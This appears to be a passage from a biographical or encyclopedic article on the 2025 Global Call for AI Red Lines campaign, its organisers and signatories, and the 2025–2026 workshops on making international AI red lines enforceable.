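The campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety organised it with The Future Society and CHAI, Jeanmaire's two known employers in the field. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories asked governments to agree on international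 red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

The organisers cited earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Both show that countries can jointly reject a technology, but they are weak models for enforcement because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system and the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding.

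The Future Society followed the Global Call with meetings on how to put red lines into practice. More than 140 people attended its Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025, and the agenda built partly on the campaign, according to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). In February 2026 The Future Society took part in an expert workshop on enforceable red lines at a meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to its *International AI Governance*. AI Safety Connect's programme in New Delhi on 18 February, around the time of India's AI summit, included a separate workshop on red lines. Jeanmaire and her co-authors had recommended that governments use that summit, then planned for November 2025, to set up technical groups to define red lines.

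Zoumpalova kept working on the subject and discussed it with her colleague Su Cizem on Project Save the World's *Draw Red Lines for AI*. There is no record of whether Jeanmaire worked on the Global Call or attended the February workshop, and no later post of hers is known.
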